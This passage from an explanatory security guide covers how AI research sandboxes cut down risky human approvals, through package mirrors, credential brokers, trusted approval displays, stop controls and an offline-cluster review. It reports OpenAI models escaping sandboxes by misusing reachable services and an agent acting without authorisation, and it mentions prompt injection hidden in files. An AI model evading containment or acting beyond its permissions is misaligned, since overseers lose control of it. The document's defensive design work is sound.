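2. Let software answer every question that has a definite answer.
3. Give a person what they need to judge the rest.
4. Assume that the person will sometimes be wrong.

Working in this order saves effort. A team that starts with the approval screen may spend months improving it for package downloads, when a copy of the packages inside the sandbox would have made most of those approvals unnecessary.

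### Removing crossings

Coding agents often request internet access to install software packages. A *package mirror* is a server inside the boundary that holds copies of approved packages. The agent installs packages from the mirror, so nobody has to approve a connection. Staff bring in new packages in batches.

Many package services can also fetch a missing package from the internet on demand. This is convenient, but the service then needs its own internet connection, which gives the sandbox an indirect route outside. A mirror that somebody fills in advance avoids this, although an agent may have to wait for the next batch.

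The access log can be used to decide which packages to stock. Suppose agents made 300 package requests last month, and 270 of them were for the same 40 packages. Stocking those 40 packages would remove 90% of the requests. The other 30 requests need a closer look, because language models sometimes generate names of packages that don't exist.

People can also load documentation, test cases and customer files before the agent starts, and a search task can use a saved collection of web pages. Whoever prepares the material can check it without an agent waiting for an answer, although they may still miss instructions hidden in a file. Tasks that need live information, such as today's exchange rate, can run in a separate sandbox that has internet access but no secrets.

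Somebody has to maintain all this. If nobody updates a package mirror, more of its packages will have known security flaws over time, and developers who cannot get a current version will look for another way to bring it in.

### How a credential broker works

Agents also need passwords and keys. The developer with the invoice bug pasted a database password into the conversation because her agent had no other way to run its tests. A *credential broker* would have made this unnecessary. This service uses or issues credentials on a program's behalf, so that no person or agent handles the long-lived secret.

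Suppose the tests have to read one table of sample invoices. With a broker, the process could work like this:

1. In advance, an administrator writes a rule that test jobs for the invoicing program may read that table, and nothing else, for 15 minutes at a time.
2. When a job starts, the platform that runs it issues a signed statement identifying the job and its machine. The agent cannot alter the statement.
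3. The job sends the statement to the broker and requests access to the table.
4. The broker checks the platform's signature and compares the request with the administrator's rule.
5. If they match, the broker has the database create a temporary account that can only read that table, and passes the login to the job.
6. After 15 minutes the login stops working. The job can request another while it is still running, and the broker cancels any that remain when it ends.

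In a stricter version, the broker keeps the login, sends the query to the database itself and returns only the answer. The agent then has no credential to leak or use elsewhere. But this takes more engineering, because the broker has to support every service in detail. Google's password manager works in a similar way for browser agents.

If a password that the company changes every 90 days leaks at a random moment, it remains usable for 45 days on average. The temporary login, leaked the same way, remains usable for an average of seven and a half minutes, or about one 8,600th as long. The broker gives less protection against an attacker who controls the running job, because the attacker can keep requesting new logins until the job ends. A job that needs an hour should therefore not be able to run for a week.

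Limiting what an account can do matters at least as much as limiting how long it has access. A table can be deleted well within fifteen minutes, so a read-only account is much safer than one that can also write.

A broker can establish which job is making a request and whether a rule covers it, but not why the agent wants the records. Because it can obtain credentials for every service it handles, it is also a valuable target and should run on its own machine, with few administrators and a log stored elsewhere. Its rules need regular review because administrators tend to widen them when a job fails, and hardly anyone complains that a rule is too broad.

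One act of vouching remains, because someone has to confirm, once, that the platform's signing key is genuine.

### Questions for software

Some transfers across the boundary will still be necessary, because new packages have to come in and results have to go out. Software can make many of the decisions these transfers require, and it applies the same check to the thousandth file as to the first.

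| Question | What software can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the expected publisher sign this file? | The signature, against a key already on record | Whether the publisher's own systems are secure |
| Is this destination allowed? | The address, the account and the type of operation, against a list | Whether the recipient should have this particular data |
| Is this the right type of file? | The structure of the whole file, whatever its name | Whether the permitted contents are sensitive |

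Checking only a destination's address is not enough to stop leaks. Claude Cowork leaked files through an address that the sandbox had to allow, and a rule that also limited transfers to the user's account would probably have blocked the leak.

File types need similar care because anyone can rename a file. A strict check reads every field and builds a new file from only the values it recognises. This works well for a table of scores but not for a trained model, where any number could be legitimate.

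The software also needs a rule for cases it cannot decide. Refusing them by default is safest, but frequent refusals push staff towards exceptions. The team should count the refusals and fix the most common causes.

### Decisions left to people

The decisions left to people should be few and hard to automate, such as whether a project needs an unfamiliar package. The approver needs a trusted display, and each approval should cover one exact action and work only once, as European payment rules require and the Bybit theft illustrates.

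For the unfamiliar package, the display might show: "Add one package to the test cluster. Requested by job 212. First published four days ago. No other project uses it." All these facts come from the mirror and the job platform, which the agent cannot edit. The agent's explanation can stay hidden until the approver has formed a first opinion.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) evaluated 15 language models as approvers, with no human subjects. A trusted display raised the share of bad requests the models caught from 30% to 98%.

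The system should also limit how many requests one person receives each day. If a proper check takes five minutes and the approver can spare an hour a day, the limit is 12. A job that reaches the limit should stop and list what it could not do. After a refusal, the system can block further requests from the same job for the same package, so the job can't get approval by rewording the request. A limit protects the approver's attention but doesn't make an unclear request clearer. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

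Refusing has to be easy in practice as well as on the screen. If one refusal halts a week-long evaluation, the approver will feel pressure to agree. The job can instead mark the refused test as "not run" and continue. If the form requires a written reason for either choice, it should require one for both, because otherwise tired people will choose whichever involves less typing.

### When the approval is wrong

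Many mistaken approvals do damage gradually, until somebody stops it:

*loss* = *rate* × (*time to notice* + *time to stop*).

Suppose someone wrongly approves a connection that can carry one megabyte a minute, and closing it takes one minute. If the approver reports the mistake after nine minutes, 10 megabytes will have left. If the approver keeps quiet and a colleague finds the connection after 12 hours, the loss will be 721 megabytes. Limiting the connection to a tenth of that speed would cut both losses by 90%, which is a reason to keep permissions small.

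Some actions, such as deleting a database, do all their harm at once. The agent can work on a copy instead, or the system can keep deleted data for 30 days. Where neither is possible, a delay before the action takes effect gives someone a chance to cancel it.

OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction through a central system called Control Room, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The delay arises because the infrastructure briefly stores the results of permission checks, much as a service may keep accepting a revoked access token. The stop works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, output from the most capable research models also stops.

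Deciding to stop an AI agent can take much longer than detecting a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected a research agent's unauthorised behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that, for the most serious alerts, staff who cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes should pause the activity. Either this alert was not in that category or the staff missed the deadline. A deadline is still a good idea, because the person on duty doesn't have to justify a pause.

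Stopping quickly also depends on people reporting their own mistakes. An organisation can promise in writing not to discipline anyone who reports their own honest mistake in approving something. Staff will believe the promise only after they see managers keep it when a mistake was expensive.

A report must then reach somebody who recognises its importance. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed agents behaving in ways the company had not allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognise the significance of this behaviour. The company has since been clarifying when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Employees can also propose incidents for public disclosure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens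 model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Automatic channels are ways through too

The main objection to this approach is that it replaces people with software that can also fail. A mirror, a broker and a gateway each handle material from both sides of the boundary, so each is a possible way through it. OpenAI and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, describe how OpenAI's models escaped from sandboxes more than once in 2026 by misusing supporting services they could reach.

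People and software fail in different ways. A person may check 20 requests a day, during office hours, and sometimes notices a problem that no rule anticipated. An automatic channel is open all night, and an agent can try it thousands of times and keep using any flaw it finds until somebody repairs it. But engineers can test the channel just as intensively before relying on it, and a repair lasts. The research on phishing training suggests that training is unlikely to improve people in a similar way.

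The choice therefore depends on how much a faulty channel would open. Packages are a good example.

| How packages get in | What a person has to judge | What a fault could open |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher carries each one on a USB drive | The contents of every package | A slow route in both directions, on the drive |
| A service fetches them on demand | Nothing | A live route to the internet |
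| Staff fill a mirror in batches through a one-way gateway | Whether each new package is needed | The mirror and any jobs that share it, but no live route out |

The batch mirror is usually the best compromise. It needs slightly more human work than the on-demand service, but a fault in it is much less serious.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced *standing privileges*, meaning access that stays in place when nobody is using it. It had also designed its network controls so that compromising one service would not be enough to gain internet access. A month later it paused training again, and Kahn concluded that the August measures had been insufficient.

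Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI decided in October to cut off internet access for its most capable models during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack the boundaries. The isolation now has three layers: a sandbox around each job, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network barrier around the cluster. After September, OpenAI also added blocks in two independent layers.

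Independence between layers matters because a fault in a service they share can defeat both. If each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of both failing is 0.01% when the failures are unrelated, but it may be close to 1% when both layers rely on the same service.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Many research jobs also stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure environments. According to EconoTimes, the company did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

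OpenAI's experience supports the objection to automatic channels with live connections. It gives much less support to bringing back manual approval, because OpenAI responded by removing the connection. Removing it does make people more important in another way, because training still needs packages, data and repairs, and someone has to arrange to bring them in without a live link.

### What security plans say about staff

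OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by employees and public release. Its headings deal with sandboxes, testing, misuse and incident response, but not with staff who move files in and out. Neither 日本時事新聞's detailed account nor EconoTimes' shorter one mentions rules for those staff. OpenAI may have such rules and keep them private, which would be reasonable for the details. Still, these accounts show outsiders how quickly a job stops, but not who may bring a drive into the building.

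The accounts also describe how a model can leave the research environment after a safety review. Employees can then use it with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The reviewers vouch for how the model will behave there, although they have only seen how it behaved in tests. OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring the model and generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review.

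Many public security plans for AI developers build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND. *Weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. According to a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five security levels. In a newsletter, RAND recommended that developers give fewer people access to weights, set up insider threat programmes and hire outside testers to simulate attackers.

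Later work focuses on the highest level, Security Level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines it as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. More than 50 participants are contributing to a standard and a technical plan for reaching it, and SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* includes insiders and suppliers in its scope. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national programme in which personnel security is one of five areas of work.

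Two publications examine data center buildings and machines. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders among the threats. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) assesses gaps in current protection and makes basic recommendations.

Much of this concern with insiders is about people who mean harm, and vetting does little about honest people who are tricked while carrying things across the boundary. RAND's advice to give fewer people access helps with both problems, because it leaves fewer people to recruit or deceive.

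RAND comes closer to addressing well-meaning people who carry information across the boundary in a follow-up report on *algorithmic insights*, the ideas behind a developer's training methods. These ideas can leak through conversations or a visible screen, so a researcher can leak one by describing it over lunch.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility. Government help might improve vetting, which private employers can do only up to a point, but the developers would still have to decide how a package gets into their own cluster.

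### Reviewing an offline evaluation cluster

Suppose a company tests unreleased AI models on an isolated cluster. Twelve researchers use it and four operators keep it running. A reviewer follows a week's work and finds four manual crossings of the security boundary. The figures are invented.

| Crossing | Original step | What the person could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Package import, 60 a week | A researcher downloads a package that an agent requested and brings it in on a USB drive | Whether the package contains anything harmful |
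| Sign-in, 120 a week | A researcher types a code from a cluster terminal into a laptop, sometimes for a colleague who sent it by chat | Where a code sent by chat came from |
| Result export, 25 a week | A researcher copies a folder of logs to a drive and labels it "results" | What a 10-megabyte log contains |
| Emergency access, about one a month | An operator phones a colleague, who reads out a shared administrator password | Who is calling, and whether the emergency is real |

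After the redesign, only nine of the 205 routine weekly crossings need a person's judgement. The reviewer also asks for evidence that each new step works. Such evidence would belong in the structured safety documentation that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for before any major training run continues.

#### Package import

Of the 60 weekly requests, 54 are for packages the cluster has imported before, and a mirror inside the cluster handles those. For the other six, a station outside the cluster fetches the package from the publisher's recorded address and checks its signature. An operator decides whether the project needs it, and a one-way gateway carries it in. A new package first waits 14 days in case other users find problems, unless it fixes a security flaw. Jobs can read from the mirror but cannot write to it.

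Many open-source packages have no publisher's signature. The station can compare their hashes with hashes recorded by other organisations. A match shows that they all received the same file, but not that its author is trustworthy.

A publisher could still release a harmful version that nobody notices within 14 days. A fault in the gateway's software could also let a bad file in, though it could not open a connection out.

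To check that these controls work, software compares every file in the mirror with the approved list each week and should find no unexplained files. Every three months, a tester submits a package with one altered character, which the station should reject. The tester also tries to write to the mirror from inside a job, which should fail. The cluster's logs should show that nobody has connected a USB drive.

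#### Sign-in

The old codes worked only because the cluster had one outgoing connection, to the company's sign-in service. The redesign removes that connection and puts a separate sign-in service inside the cluster. This closes a network route and ends the need for people to carry codes across the boundary. Researchers sign in with passkeys stored on hardware keys, which they plug into a terminal in the room. Jobs get their access from a credential broker.

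People can still leave a terminal unlocked, or lend a colleague their key and its PIN. The change also adds a new manual step, because an operator has to carry an updated staff list across the boundary every day so that former employees lose access. The personnel system signs the list, and the cluster rejects it if it has been altered since signing, so the operator only has to deliver it.

The reviewer checks that a network test finds no outgoing connection and that the sign-in log contains no device codes. When the personnel department removes a test employee from the list, that employee should lose access within a day. The reviewer can also compare sign-ins with door records, since a sign-in by someone who was not in the building suggests a borrowed key.

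#### Result export

A 10-megabyte log contains roughly 1.7 million words, which would take about 111 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers who labelled these files "results" therefore cannot have read them in full.

Most researchers only need the scores. Software inside the cluster now builds a new file with a whole-number score from 0 to 100 for each of 500 tests, always in the same order, and a one-way gateway sends it out. With 101 possible values per score, the file can carry at most

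500 × log₂ 101 ≈ 3,330 bits,

or about 416 bytes, which is one 24,000th of the original log. That is still enough space for a password, so the format limits a leak without ruling one out. If researchers need only the average, rounded to a whole number, the limit falls below seven bits.

Researchers read the full logs on terminals inside the security boundary. Anyone who wants to quote from a log can ask to release up to 500 words, and a colleague who did not choose the passage reads it first. The company expects three such requests a week.

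Even a short passage may carry a prompt injection, so staff should open released text only in programs that cannot act on it. Researchers can also remember what they read in the logs and repeat it outside.

The number of bytes that leave through the gateway should match the total size of the approved files, after allowing for the gateway's retransmissions. Testers can add marked records to the logs and confirm that none comes out. For the quoted passages, the reviewer checks how long the colleague had the text open.

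#### Emergency access

The old procedure used the same password for every emergency. The new one has separate rules for stopping a job and for gaining control of a machine. A stopped job is usually easy to restart, so anyone on duty can stop one alone and without giving a reason.

Administrator access requires two operators, each with their own hardware key. They meet at a terminal in the building, where they can check what a caller has told them against the machine's status screen. They record an incident number, and the broker issues a login that works on one machine for 30 minutes. A third person receives an alert. If the broker has failed, the operators can use a sealed password from a safe and must change it the same day.

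Both operators may still misread the same screen or believe the same false alarm. The sealed password also gives as much access as the shared one it replaced, although using it leaves a broken seal.

Real emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence, so the company runs a drill every three months and times it. If the operators need an hour to get access, they will probably go back to sharing a password. Every administrator login in the broker's log should match an incident number and have expired on time. Some drills should be false calls that the operators are supposed to refuse. If they have never refused one, the reviewer should not count the procedure as sound.
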